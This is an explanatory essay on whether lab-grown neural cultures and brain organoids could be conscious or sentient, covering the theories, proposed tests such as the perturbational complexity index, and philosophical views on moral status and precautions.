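| Theory | Flat culture | Isolated organoid | Organoid with several regions and a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Very unlikely | Unlikely without specialised regions | Possible if information spreads between regions |
| Integrated information | Probably a trace of experience | Probably some experience | Probably more, mainly because of its internal connections |
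| Higher-order | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Possible only if it monitors its own states |
| Recurrent processing | Unclear | Unclear | More plausible if it combines sensory signals |
| Brainstem-centred | No | No, unless it has a working midbrain | A serious possibility with a working midbrain |
| Biological naturalism | Alive, but with nothing else in its favour | Much the same | More plausible if it regulates its body |

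The last column describes a system that nobody has built. Its entries hold only if the added regions and body work together as a brain and body do, and adding them does not guarantee this.

Birch notes that cortical organoids reverse a pattern seen in debates about animal sentience. Scientists who emphasise the midbrain tend to attribute sentience widely, because many animals have a midbrain or something similar, while those who emphasise the cortex are more sceptical. But scientists who emphasise the cortex have more reason to worry that cortical organoids might be sentient.

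### Is living tissue more likely to be conscious than silicon?

Some theories tie consciousness to what a system does, and others to what it is made of. Suppose engineers wrote a program that reproduced every spike in a culture with exact timing. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the culture and the program are either both conscious or both unconscious. If it depends on living matter, only the culture could be conscious.

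These views can rank existing systems in opposite orders. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, processes far more information than a CL1 and uses it in more complex ways. A self-driving car tracks roads and pedestrians. Theories based on function therefore give more reason to suspect consciousness in either than in a culture that can barely play Pong. Croxford and Bayne similarly write that people who think consciousness requires representations should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about disembodied organoids.

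Biological naturalism reverses this ranking, because a culture is alive and a chatbot is not. An opinion article in The Nerve says that the biologist Richard Dawkins talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude for three days and could not persuade himself that it was not conscious. The article replies that intelligence is about doing things, while consciousness is about experience. By that reasoning, neither a chatbot's fluent answers nor a culture's poor play is good evidence about whether it is conscious.

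The two groups are not perfectly separate. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical blog post, notes that Seth is open to consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". IIT does not fit neatly into either group, because it bases consciousness on how a system's physical parts affect one another. An ordinary computer would have very little integrated information whatever program it ran, but a brain-inspired chip wired like a culture might have about as much as the culture.

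Someone could consider a culture more likely than a chatbot to be conscious and still think that both are almost certainly unconscious, so a ranking does not establish how likely either one is to be conscious.

SBI also combines neurons and silicon. In the Doom system, software interpreted the screen and learned from rewards, while neurons passed signals between parts of the software. On a function-based view, the software could be part of whatever was conscious, but on a biological view only the tissue could be, even if the software did nearly all the computation.

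### What do researchers think about current systems?

Most researchers who have published a view doubt that current organoids are conscious. Wood and colleagues, who dispute the sceptics' confidence, list several examples. A 2023 survey of organoid scientists concluded that their community did not yet consider the possibility of consciousness relevant. Germany's national academy of sciences does not expect organoids to become conscious in the foreseeable future. The International Society for Stem Cell Research found "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain perception.

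Niikawa and colleagues are an exception. According to Croxford and Bayne, they want scientists to assume, as a precaution, that existing organoids are conscious. Birch takes a middle position, that current organoids are not sentience candidates but research may soon create some that are.

Most of this debate concerns organoids, and the case for sentience is even weaker for flat cultures. Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues write in *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States* that there is no evidence that simple systems in a dish can have morally relevant traits. Two of the four authors work for Cortical Labs, which has an interest in the answer, but independent researchers mostly agree.

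"No evidence of sentience" is different from "evidence of no sentience". Failing to find a sign of something counts against it only if we would expect to find the sign when the thing is there. Suppose someone gives a system a 1% chance of being sentient and then looks for signs that a system without sentience would never show. If a sentient system would show them 90% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to:

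(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) = about 0.1%

If it would show them only 5% of the time, the probability barely changes:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99) = about 0.95%

An isolated organoid is like the second case. It cannot cry out, pull away or report anything, so the fact that nobody has seen it suffer is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A closed loop gives tissue some behaviour, but tissue that can only move a paddle up or down has little means of expressing distress.

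There is also some evidence against sentience. Brain-dead patients show that human brains need a working brainstem to be sentient, and the cerebellum shows that billions of neurons can be active without producing experience. Birch notes that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortical tissue for many years without anyone suggesting they might be sentient. This is strong evidence against sentience in a flat culture, which has no brainstem and even less structure than those samples. It is weaker evidence for organoids with several regions, and would be much weaker still if one of them developed a working brainstem.

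## How would anyone tell whether it was sentient?

People can say that they are in pain, and animals limp, flinch and avoid whatever hurt them. Neural tissue in a dish does none of this, so researchers have proposed testing its electrical activity, its anatomy or its choices in a closed loop. Some of these tests work well on people, but nobody has been able to validate any of them on lab-grown tissue, because no culture or organoid is already known to be sentient.

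### Why the usual evidence is missing

Neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with an experience by comparing recordings with what people report. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Goddard, Tomaskovic-Crook and colleagues, 2023) points out that organoids cannot give such reports.

A closed loop lets tissue act, but only in ways its decoder allows. A programmer could use the spikes that moved DishBrain's paddle to fire a gun instead, or to display the word "ouch". The word would not be evidence of pain, because the programmer chose it.

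Connecting the tissue to a real muscle does not solve this, because nerve signals can make a muscle contract whether or not anything feels them. *'Consciousnessoids'* (Lavazza, 2021) describes organoids that sent nerve fibres into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the adjacent muscle contract.

A test of consciousness that doesn't rely on behaviour still has to be validated. Doctors trust a pregnancy test because they can find out later whether the people who took it were pregnant. Researchers can similarly validate a consciousness test on sleeping people by waking them and asking whether they were dreaming. They can't validate it on organoids this way, because no later evidence will show which organoids were conscious.

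### Measuring the response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) has the best record of detecting consciousness in people. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull, record the response with electrodes on the scalp, and measure how much a computer can compress the recording. In dreamless sleep, the response usually stays local or looks much the same everywhere, so the recording compresses well. In a waking brain, the response spreads between regions that each respond differently, so the recording has less repetition and compresses less.

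The researchers repeat the pulse many times and keep only activity that reliably follows it. They turn this activity into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives a formula for the score that we can write as:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds, and L is the number of entries in the grid. H corrects for the share of entries that are ones, since a nearly empty grid is easy to compress. Suppose a grid has 60 rows and 100 columns, and a tenth of its 6,000 entries are ones. H is then about 0.47, and a random grid of this kind would contain about 224 patterns. A response with 45 patterns would score 0.20, and one with 112 would score 0.50.

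*A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) describes tests of the index on healthy people who were awake, asleep or dreaming, on people under one of three anaesthetics, and on patients emerging from coma. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states without error in a comparison group of 150 people. They then tested 43 patients who seemed to be in a vegetative state, and nine scored above the cut-off. The index may therefore detect consciousness that behaviour does not reveal.

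In 2018, Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini proposed using this approach on organoids. According to Goddard and colleagues, Lavazza and Massimini argued that even a "mere glimmer" of consciousness would be cause for concern.

The human cut-off can't simply be applied to a dish, because the stimulation and recording are different. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* describes a version for slices of animal brain. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, adapted the index to flat cultures of rat neurons:

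| | People | Brain slices | Flat rat cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Magnetic pulse through the skull | Electrical pulse about every 10 seconds | Electrical pulse every 5 seconds |
| Recording | Waves at the scalp | Spiking activity in the slice | Spikes at 59 electrodes |
| Independent check on consciousness | People's reports | None | None |
| Effect of a more wakeful state or chemicals that imitate one | Score rises clearly | Score rises | Score rises only moderately |

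Colombi and colleagues ran nine experiments on cultures that were five to seven weeks old. They stimulated each culture at two sites, 120 times per site, then added carbachol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's arousal chemicals, and repeated the stimulation. The cultures' spontaneous activity became much more complex, but their PCI rose only moderately. The researchers, who include Massimini, suggest that a high PCI also requires the right circuit structure.

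This is some evidence that flat cultures lack whatever the index detects in a waking brain. But a slice of cortex scores higher when a drug changes its activity, and few people would say that the slice wakes up. If it doesn't, a rise in the index is not enough to establish consciousness.

A device could also get a high score without being anything like a brain. Suppose a box with 60 lights plays back the same irregular sequence of flashes whenever someone presses a button. The response is reliable and hard to compress, so the box would score close to 1, even though no light affects any other. In a person, we know the response has spread through connected neurons, and interpreting the index depends on knowing that.

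Organoids are also difficult to test in practice. Researchers need a stable response to average over many pulses, but *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) describes responses that weaken with repeated stimulation. According to the paper, it is unclear whether organoids perform any structured computation beyond firing together.

Doctors can use the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in people without accepting any theory of consciousness, because its scores match people's reports of whether they were conscious. An organoid can't report anything, so its score is informative only if we have correctly explained why the index works in people. Goddard and colleagues trace the index to integrated information theory and argue that the theory's minimal kind of consciousness would not be enough to matter morally. Even if the index detects consciousness, it doesn't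 test for sentience, because it can't distinguish a pleasant dream from a nightmare.

### Rhythms like a premature baby's

The rhythms that Trujillo and colleagues recorded in organoids in 2019 depended on the main chemicals neurons use to excite and inhibit one another. This suggests the rhythms came from communication between cells rather than a fault in the recording.

Lavazza writes that the team's software, trained on premature babies' brain waves, "found no significant differences" between the babies' waves and the organoids'. This overstates the result, because the software only had to estimate age. A model that has learned that taller children tend to be older could rank saplings by age, but that wouldn't show that trees resemble children in any other way.

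Another problem is that the babies in the comparison group may not all have been able to feel pain. Their ages ranged from 24 to 38 weeks after conception according to Lavazza, or 25 to 39 according to Goddard and colleagues. Goddard and colleagues report that some researchers think a fetus can feel pain from about 20 weeks, while others think this begins in the third trimester or after birth. So even if an organoid's brain waves perfectly matched those of a baby 25 weeks after conception, it would still be unclear whether the organoid felt anything.

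Some of the concern comes from gamma waves, fast rhythms that may help combine information from different parts of the brain into one experience. Organoids produce them after six to ten months. But gamma activity can persist under anaesthesia, so finding it does not establish consciousness even in an adult.

### Looking for the right anatomy

Researchers can check for some anatomical features with a microscope or by measuring which genes are active, so the tissue does not need to do anything. The evidence that these features matter for sentience comes mainly from people with brain injuries and from studies of development.

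One obvious sign to look for is a pain pathway, which runs from nerve cells that detect damage to the brain. But detecting damage, which biologists call nociception, can happen without any feeling of pain. During surgery under general anaesthesia, these nerve cells still send signals, but the patient feels nothing. The four-part sensory pathway grown at Stanford carries such signals as far as cortical tissue. It is a useful model for pain research, but only weak evidence that the tissue feels pain.

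A working brainstem, Birch's criterion for a sentience candidate, would be more significant. To show that it works, researchers would have to find cells that express the right genes and also show that the brainstem changes activity in the rest of the organoid. Even that would not establish sentience, because the human evidence shows that people need a brainstem to be sentient, but not that a brainstem and some cortex are enough in a dish.

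Another approach is to compare an organoid's overall development with a fetus's and take precautions once the organoid resembles a 20-week fetus. But lab-grown tissue may skip stages or develop features in a different order. Goddard and colleagues describe a proposal to avoid this problem by looking directly for the structures that pain requires.

*Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* suggests looking at how information flows through the tissue instead of what the tissue looks like. Researchers could then predict what an organoid with a given kind of flow should be able to do, and test the prediction. There is no agreed list of features to look for. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids in research* lists the choice of anatomical or functional "hallmarks" as a question for future guidance to settle.

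### Would it pay a price to avoid something?

Scientists who study animal sentience often look for trade-offs. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to leave a type of shell they preferred. A fixed reflex would have driven them out of both types equally often, so the crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the value of the shell. Feelings are one way a brain might compare such different things.

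An experimenter could run a similar test on a culture. The culture might control a simulated agent that has to cross an area of random pulses to reach food, while the experimenter varies the amount of food and the number of pulses. No published SBI experiment seems to have done this.

The result would be hard to interpret, because a very simple program can make the same trade-off:

value of crossing = 2 × food - pulses

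With 3 units of food and 8 pulses, the value is -2 and the program stays. With 5 units of food and the same 8 pulses, the value is +2 and the program crosses, so it trades off food against pulses without feeling anything.

In a closed loop, the software might also weigh food against pulses. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to freeze the encoder and decoder and send the food and pulse signals to the tissue separately, so that only the tissue could combine them. A trade-off would then show that the tissue weighs one signal against the other, but "food" would still be only the experimenter's label for a signal. A culture gets the same nutrients whether or not its agent eats, whereas a crab needs a shell to survive.

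### Starting with simple cultures

In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Kagan and colleagues propose using neural cultures to test the markers themselves. They note that in people it is hard to separate the activity behind an experience from the activity behind attention, memory or speech. Cultures are much simpler, and a closed loop can give them a structured environment to respond to.

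Their method is to look for the same marker in people, animals, organoids and flat cultures, then add complexity one step at a time. If a marker appears in people but never in simpler systems, it may depend on structures that only people have. If it appears in a culture only after researchers add a certain cell type or pattern of stimulation, they have learned part of what produces it.

Kagan and colleagues have already applied this reasoning to neural criticality, a balance between ordered and disordered activity that other researchers had suggested as a sign of consciousness. Flat cultures also show criticality, especially while playing a simulated game, so the team concludes that it can't serve as a marker of consciousness by itself.

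This conclusion assumes that flat cultures are not conscious. The assumption is probably right, but the method relies on it and so can't test it. Someone who thought cultures might be conscious could read the same result as evidence in their favour. The assumption becomes less secure as researchers study more complex organoids, and it will be harder to tell whether a marker has failed or has detected consciousness.

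The proposal could also create the consciousness it is meant to detect. Lavazza discusses joining separately grown brain regions to study how consciousness arises, and warns that experiments on human organoids suspected of being partly conscious would be ethically very questionable. He suggests using primate organoids instead, but acknowledges that these might also feel pain.

The two Cortical Labs employees behind the proposal have an interest in related patents, and Kagan also owns shares in the company. Cortical Labs would benefit if cultures became a standard tool for studying consciousness. The proposal could still be right, but these interests are a reason for independent laboratories to choose the markers and decide in advance which results would count as a pass.

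### Is it at least an agent?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, address a narrower question. An agent is roughly something that can act towards goals of its own. Behaviour is a poor guide to agency, they argue, because the best poker player can lose with bad cards and a thermostat can reach its target without being an agent. They look instead at how a system transforms the information it receives, and define three classes:

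- **Class I** systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The response, R, is the input, I, multiplied by a factor, α, plus random noise, ε. The factor may change over time, but not because of the input.
- **Class II** systems transform the input in a more complex way, and may remember earlier inputs, but the rule is fixed: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems change their own rule: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t)). The rule for the next step, T_(t+1), depends on the current rule and the current response.

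The team illustrated the classes with simulations. For Class II it used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. When the voltage repeatedly rises and falls, a plot of current against voltage forms a loop, because the same voltage gives different currents depending on what came before. For Class III the team added a slow mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity according to its recent activity, so the loop gradually moves and changes shape.

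Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are. Cultures probably belong to Class III, since activity changes their synapses. So does the adaptive memristor, which is why belonging to the class is only weak evidence that a culture is an agent.

It can also be hard to tell which class a system belongs to. A culture's responses may drift because its cells are dying, and a Class I system's factor is allowed to drift too. To show that the tissue's own activity changed the rule, researchers would have to give matched cultures different histories and compare them afterwards. The boundary between Classes II and III also depends on how the system is described. If the changing rule T is treated as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows one fixed rule, G.

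Agency is the capacity to act and sentience is the capacity to feel, and either might exist without the other. Kagan and colleagues discuss people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and can respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. Conversely, a being that suffered but couldn't pursue any goal would be sentient without being an agent. They say that even a high degree of agency isn't enough to give a system moral status, because they think the agency must be conscious. Of the six researchers, only Kagan lists an affiliation with Cortical Labs.

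### A false positive and a false negative

Suppose a culture steers an agent through a simulated room. When the agent is in one corner, the software sends the culture pulses until a certain group of cells fires, which makes the agent leave. The group fires after 40% of the pulses at first and after 80% an hour later.

The timing rule for synapses could produce what looks to an observer like a culture learning to escape an unpleasant stimulus. It produced the same change in Sinapayen and colleagues' three simulated neurons, so a test that treated learned avoidance as a sign of suffering would give a false positive for them. The culture's avoidance therefore gives us no reason to think it feels something. Knowing the mechanism does not prove that the culture feels nothing, though, since animals also learn through changes in their synapses.

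Suppose that an organoid with a working brainstem is in distress, and that its electrodes touch only its underside. The decoder steers the agent left or right by dividing the spike count in each of two regions by its usual count and comparing the two ratios. Normally each region produces 20 spikes. Distress doubles both counts to 40, so both ratios rise from 1 to 2. Because the ratios are still equal, the agent behaves exactly as before. If most of the unusual activity is deep inside the organoid, a PCI test with the same electrodes could miss it as well.

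Researchers examining the raw recording would notice the extra spikes, but they wouldn't know whether these meant distress, pleasure or neither. Awareness can be hard to detect in people too. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman who appeared to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and a brain scan showed the same response as in healthy volunteers. This test can't be used on an organoid because it relied on the woman understanding the request.

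### How far could several tests change someone's mind?

Using several tests together helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose someone gives an organoid a 1% chance of being sentient, or odds of 1 to 99. It then passes three tests, and each pass is three times as likely if the organoid is sentient as if it is not. If the tests are independent, the odds become 27 to 99, and the probability rises to about 21%.

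The tests might not be independent, because mature, well-connected tissue is more likely to pass all of them whether or not it is sentient. If passing all three is only four times as likely for a sentient organoid as for a non-sentient one, the probability of sentience rises to 3.9%. Nobody can measure these ratios without a group of organoids already known to be sentient. A sceptic could reasonably think that a sentient organoid is only 1.1 times as likely to pass each test, which would leave the probability at 1.3%.

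A person's views about consciousness also limit how much the tests can change their mind. Someone who is 70% sure that consciousness requires a body can't give a bodiless organoid more than a 30% chance of being conscious, unless the results also make them less sure that a body is required. Complex activity might make them somewhat less sure, since Croxford and Bayne expect tissue that grows without a body to remain poorly organised.

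Test results should barely change a reasonable person's confidence that today's flat cultures are sentient. The cultures pass the tests for criticality and adaptive processing, but much simpler systems can pass them too. An arousal drug also changes the cultures' perturbational complexity index (PCI) less than it changes a brain slice's.

The most persuasive result would come from changes within a single organoid. Suppose an organoid with a working brainstem cycled between sleep and waking, and its PCI rose during waking, fell during sleep and fell again under several different anaesthetics. This would match much of the pattern that makes PCI credible in people, although the organoid could not add reports of its experience as people can. It would not be proof, because brain slices already show a small part of that pattern. But it could reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance that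 the organoid was sentient from around 1% to 10% or more. It would not show whether any experiences it had were good or bad.

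## What would be owed to such a system?

Someone who wrecks a CL1 wrongs the customer who bought it, just as someone who scratches a car wrongs its owner and not the car. Whether they could also wrong the neurons inside the CL1 depends on whether those neurons have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about what gives something moral status, and their answers imply different duties towards the same tissue.

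### What could give neural tissue moral status?

The most commonly cited ground for moral status is sentience. Beating a stray dog is wrong even though nobody owns it, because the beating hurts the dog. Yokoro (2023), in *Some Perspectives on Moral Status of Human Brain Organoids*, uses a similar example but thinks sentience can't be the only ground. A permanently unconscious patient feels nothing, yet most people would object if doctors treated the patient as a thing.

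Critics also say that sentience is useless as a standard because nobody can tell which systems have it. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023), in *Human Brain Organoids*, answer that this confuses what gives a being moral status with how we detect it. An organoid in pain would matter morally even if no test could detect the pain.

Experiences that feel neither good nor bad are a harder case. Animals that have only neutral experiences may seldom evolve, but a laboratory could grow just the brain regions that produce, for example, experiences of smell. Yokoro thinks that a being with rich enough experiences of this kind would deserve respect. He also reports a counterexample: a world whose only creatures experience nothing but brightness doesn't seem clearly better than a world without consciousness.

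Other philosophers put more weight on higher mental capacities, such as having plans and desires about one's own future. A being with such desires loses something when it dies, even if it dies painlessly. According to one theory of well-being, a being's life goes better when its desires are fulfilled, whether or not it feels anything when they are. Lavazza and Reichlin object that this standard would exclude animals that suffer but can't plan, as well as people with severe cognitive disabilities. The standard might also include a computer that reasons without feeling anything.

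A third view is that being human matters in itself. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay compares humanity to a family. Parents have special duties to their child whatever the child's abilities, and on her view humans have similar duties to one another. This explains why an unconscious patient still has moral status. The philosopher Jeff McMahan had earlier objected that giving someone status just for being human resembles the worst kind of nationalism. Kittay replied that drawing the line by mental capacities also comes close to that kind of nationalism. Yokoro adds that giving status to humans takes none away from animals, which is true until someone has to choose between them, such as when deciding whether to test a drug on a human organoid or a mouse.

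Human cells alone don't make something a human being, since a skin sample has them too. Yokoro relies on animalism, the theory that each of us is a living human organism. Peter van Inwagen, one of its defenders, argued that a severed head on life support would still be an organism, because the brain does the complex work of regulating life and needs little more than a pump to supply it with blood. Yokoro infers that a future organoid that could sustain itself in this way might be a brain-sized human being, with moral status even if it were unconscious.

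Current systems fall far short of this, since pumps and heaters do the regulating in a CL1. The comparison is also imperfect because the person in van Inwagen's example was once a whole human being and has lost most of their body, while an organoid was never a whole human being.

Potential is another possible ground for protecting such a system. People protect newborns, who can't make plans, partly because of what they will become. But the potential to gain a right is different from having it. A medical student, for example, may not yet perform surgery. If potential were enough, almost any cell might count, because biologists can now turn a skin cell into a stem cell. An organoid also can't grow into a person as an embryo can. It might develop new abilities, but that is mainly a reason to keep checking what it can do.

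Finally, some philosophers judge moral status by relationships. One version, ethical behaviourism, looks at how an entity interacts with beings that already have moral status. Its advantage is that we can observe interactions, unlike feelings. However, an organoid could be in agony and still have no status under this view because nobody had given it a way to interact. Strong human attachment isn't enough to establish moral status either, since musicians can love their violins and violins have no moral status.

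The table applies these grounds to a flat culture, an isolated organoid and an embodied organoid that senses its surroundings and controls a robot as it develops. Researchers have linked organoids to robots, but nobody has grown an organoid this way. Most entries are inferences from the arguments above.

| Ground | Flat culture | Isolated organoid | Embodied organoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Almost certainly no status | None for today's organoids; some if one could feel | Status if it has feelings |
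| Higher mental capacities | None | None | Some if it has desires about its future |
| Human membership | None, because it is not an organism | None unless it can sustain its own life | Possible if it regulates a living body |
| Potential | None | Very little | Some if it keeps gaining abilities |
| Relations | Very little | Almost none | The strongest claim, even if it feels nothing |

The view in the third row applies only to human tissue. The Santa Cruz team's pole-balancing organoids came from mice, so on that view they would have no claim even if human organoids with the same abilities did.

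### Does human brain tissue deserve respect anyway?

Lavazza and Reichlin argue that people might have reasons to treat human brain tissue with care even if it isn't conscious. They compare organoids to fetuses that scientists might one day grow in artificial wombs purely for research. No child would result, but treating the fetuses as equipment could encourage people to take the same attitude to other human life, such as embryos. They worry that an "intelligent brain in a hybrid computer" might similarly weaken the values that protect human beings.

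This is a prediction about how people will behave, and there is no evidence yet that using a CL1 makes anyone treat patients or embryos worse. If it is right, the duty is owed to those patients and embryos rather than to the culture.

Lavazza and Reichlin concede that general appeals to dignity are easy to answer. For example, a laboratory could edit the cells' DNA so that it no longer matched the donor or anyone else who has ever lived. They think the strongest argument is that many users would feel uneasy about a device containing part of a human "mini-brain". They compare this to lab-grown human meat, which most people would refuse to eat even though it could spare farm animals. They accept that such unease may fade as people get used to the technology. Companies may have reason to respect the unease in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the tissue has interests.

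### Koplin and Savulescu's three levels

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu propose rules for three kinds of organoid. The first kind could not plausibly be conscious, because it is less developed than the brain of a 20-week fetus. Researchers could use it under the existing rules for stem cells and human tissue.

The second kind might be conscious. Researchers could use it only if:

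- the expected benefits justify the costs, including any harm to the organoids;
- tissue that isn't conscious would not answer the question;
- they use as few organoids as possible;
- the organoids have no more capacity for suffering than the research needs;
- the research causes no more harm than it needs to;
- the organoids suffer no severe long-term harm, unless a critically important goal requires it.

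The third kind could develop advanced mental abilities. A mature organoid that interacts with its surroundings is the main example. Four more rules would apply:

- Researchers check for any advanced abilities it could plausibly develop, and overestimate them if in doubt.
- Its abilities are no more sophisticated than the research needs.
- Researchers meet its welfare needs, perhaps including stimulation or company, unless this would defeat the purpose of the research.
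- When they weigh benefits against harms, they take its abilities and moral status into account.

The framework draws on the ethics of animal research, especially the "three Rs" of replacing animals, reducing the number used and refining methods so that the animals suffer less. Koplin and Savulescu even suggest editing an organoid's genes so that it can't feel pain.

They do not ban research at any level. They argue that absolute prohibitions on harming someone without consent protect only persons, meaning beings with abilities such as rationality or sophisticated self-awareness. They add that society already allows harmful experiments on mice, which are conscious. Readers who think those experiments are wrong will find the comparison with mice unconvincing.

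The 20-week line comes from research on fetuses. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks and of pain at about 30, and Koplin and Savulescu chose 20 to be cautious. In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2021) reply that other researchers take 12 weeks seriously, and that estimates for fetuses are too uncertain to use for organoids. They would rather look for signs of sentience in organoids directly and use the results to improve policy on fetuses.

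A further problem for SBI is that a flat culture does not go through the stages of fetal brain development, so nobody can say how many weeks of gestation it corresponds to.

The rules are also written for research. A researcher needs only enough organoids to answer a question, whereas a company that rents out computing will run as many units as customers pay for. If a culture might be conscious, using it to test a treatment for epilepsy could pass the first rule for possibly conscious organoids, but using it to play Doom probably could not.

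Lavazza and Reichlin are stricter in one respect, recommending that researchers not use organoids that have experiences except in medical work aimed at cures. They find it morally problematic to create conscious organoids and make them suffer just to learn how consciousness works. Their recommendation would limit Kagan and colleagues' plan to study consciousness by making cultures more complex step by step.

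### Birch's precautionary approach

Brain inflammation left Kate Bainbridge unresponsive for about five months when she was 26. Her clinicians assumed she was unconscious and did not explain what they were doing to her. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she wrote that having her airway suctioned had been painful and terrifying. Birch opens *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) with her case to argue that nobody should assume a being feels nothing when it realistically might feel something. The case is much stronger evidence about patients than about cell cultures, since her brain had supported consciousness for 26 years.

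Birch's central idea is the sentience candidate. To be one, a system must have a realistic possibility of being sentient, and we must know enough about it to identify what might harm it and to design precautions.

A system that doesn't qualify as a candidate can still be an "investigation priority" if more research could plausibly change that and if people are treating it in ways that might then call for precautions.

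Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without asking which precautions would be proportionate. He proposes that a proportionate precaution should be permissible in principle, reduce the risk to an acceptable level, be no more burdensome than necessary, and be consistent with how we treat similar risks.

If an organoid with a working brainstem became a candidate and its owner planned to dispose of it, giving it an anaesthetic first would probably pass all four tests, because it would be cheap, violate nobody's rights and match the care that laboratories take with mice. Closing every organoid laboratory would fail the third test, because most organoids have no brainstem. For research on candidates, Birch suggests measures ranging from licences like those for animal experiments to a ban on the type of organoid involved.

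A common objection is that precaution would stop harmless research, because nobody can prove that a given tissue is not sentient. This would be a serious problem for a rule that protected everything that might conceivably feel. Such a rule might require laboratories to protect even kidney organoids, because integrated information theory leaves open that they are conscious. Animals could also suffer if the rule held back organoid research, because organoids may replace some of the mice and rats that scientists now use.

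Birch shares this worry, and his two conditions are meant to set a threshold. He and Browning had earlier suggested a more specific one: research on an organoid should be regulated if the organoid contains structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for conscious experience according to any "serious and credible" theory. They deliberately set this bar low. They include Merker's midbrain theory, for example, although they say it has few supporters and fairly weak evidence. They add that regulating research means weighing its harms against its benefits, not stopping it, and that few people accept the loss of medical advances as a reason to leave animal research unregulated.

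A threshold answers the objection only if people can agree on which theories to take seriously. Birch takes Merker's theory seriously but sets aside integrated information theory, whose supporters could call this arbitrary.

Birch's second condition also makes it harder for a system to qualify for protection when we know less about what would be bad for it. Making the system an investigation priority partly remedies this problem, because it gives people a reason to find out.

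### What could harm it?

The most obvious possible harm is random stimulation after a mistake. In the Pong experiment, each miss led to four seconds of unpredictable pulses. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so it received these pulses for about 276 seconds, or nearly a quarter of the session. If the pulses felt bad, the culture would suffer a lot for a small improvement at Pong. If it felt nothing, they would harm it only by damaging its cells or frustrating a desire, and there is no sign that a culture has desires.

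We also can't assume that the random pulses would be the unpleasant ones, since the orderly bursts after a hit were twenty times as fast and might feel worse. Scientists can study an unfamiliar animal's wild relatives or see how it fares in different living conditions, but a culture has no wild relatives and shows no preferences we know how to read. A cautious laboratory could look for gentler feedback that works equally well, but the Pong team's results suggest that this might be difficult, because cultures that received silence after a miss did not improve significantly.

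Leaving the system without input between sessions might also harm it through sensory deprivation, which Koplin and Savulescu worry about. But a quiet period might equally be a relief, especially if the system disliked the stimulation. Deprivation that didn't feel bad could still matter if neutral experiences are valuable, because the system would miss out on them.

Disposal is different, because painless death can be a harm. A culture in a CL1 lasts up to six months, and then the owner replaces it. If the only thing that matters is avoiding bad feelings, a painless death does the culture no harm. It could still be a loss if the culture would otherwise have had good experiences. On the other views, the reason to object depends on what the system is like:

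- If it has desires about its future, death frustrates them, even if it never feels frustrated.
- If rich neutral experiences are valuable, death ends them.
- If it is a living human organism, Yokoro's argument gives a reason not to treat it as waste, even if it has never been conscious.

None of these descriptions fits a current flat culture. For more advanced tissue, Lavazza and Reichlin recommend the precautions laboratories already take with animals, such as sedation. Sedation could make disposal painless, but it would be of little use during a game because it would suppress the activity the game depends on.

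Running the same protocol on many units multiplies whatever harm it does, without making it worse for any single culture. A protocol that does no harm to each culture is therefore still harmless when run on a thousand. The exception is Lavazza and Reichlin's concern about human attitudes, since mass production might encourage people to see human tissue as a commodity. Using one protocol everywhere also lets the company update every unit at once if someone finds a gentler one.

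### Two victims or 2,000?

Suppose a site has 1,000 units and replaces each culture twice a year, so that it uses 2,000 cultures annually. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that this type of culture is sentient. Both the number of units and the probability are only for illustration. The expected number of sentient cultures is:

0.001 × 2,000 = 2 a year

But there is almost no chance that exactly two of them are sentient. The cultures contain the same kinds of cells and grow in the same way, so if one can feel, the others probably can too. There is therefore a 99.9% chance that none are sentient and a 0.1% chance that all 2,000 are. (Batches vary, so the truth could lie in between, but "all or none" is a better approximation than "two".)

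The average hides this because very different situations can produce it. In the table, the first column imagines that each culture has its own separate 0.1% chance of being sentient:

| | Separate chances | One shared chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sentient cultures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none are sentient | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 2,000 are sentient | Practically zero | 0.1% |

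If each culture's chance of being sentient is independent of the others', the site would probably harm a few sentient cultures every year. But if either all of the cultures are sentient or none are, the site almost certainly harms none, with a small chance that it is harming thousands.

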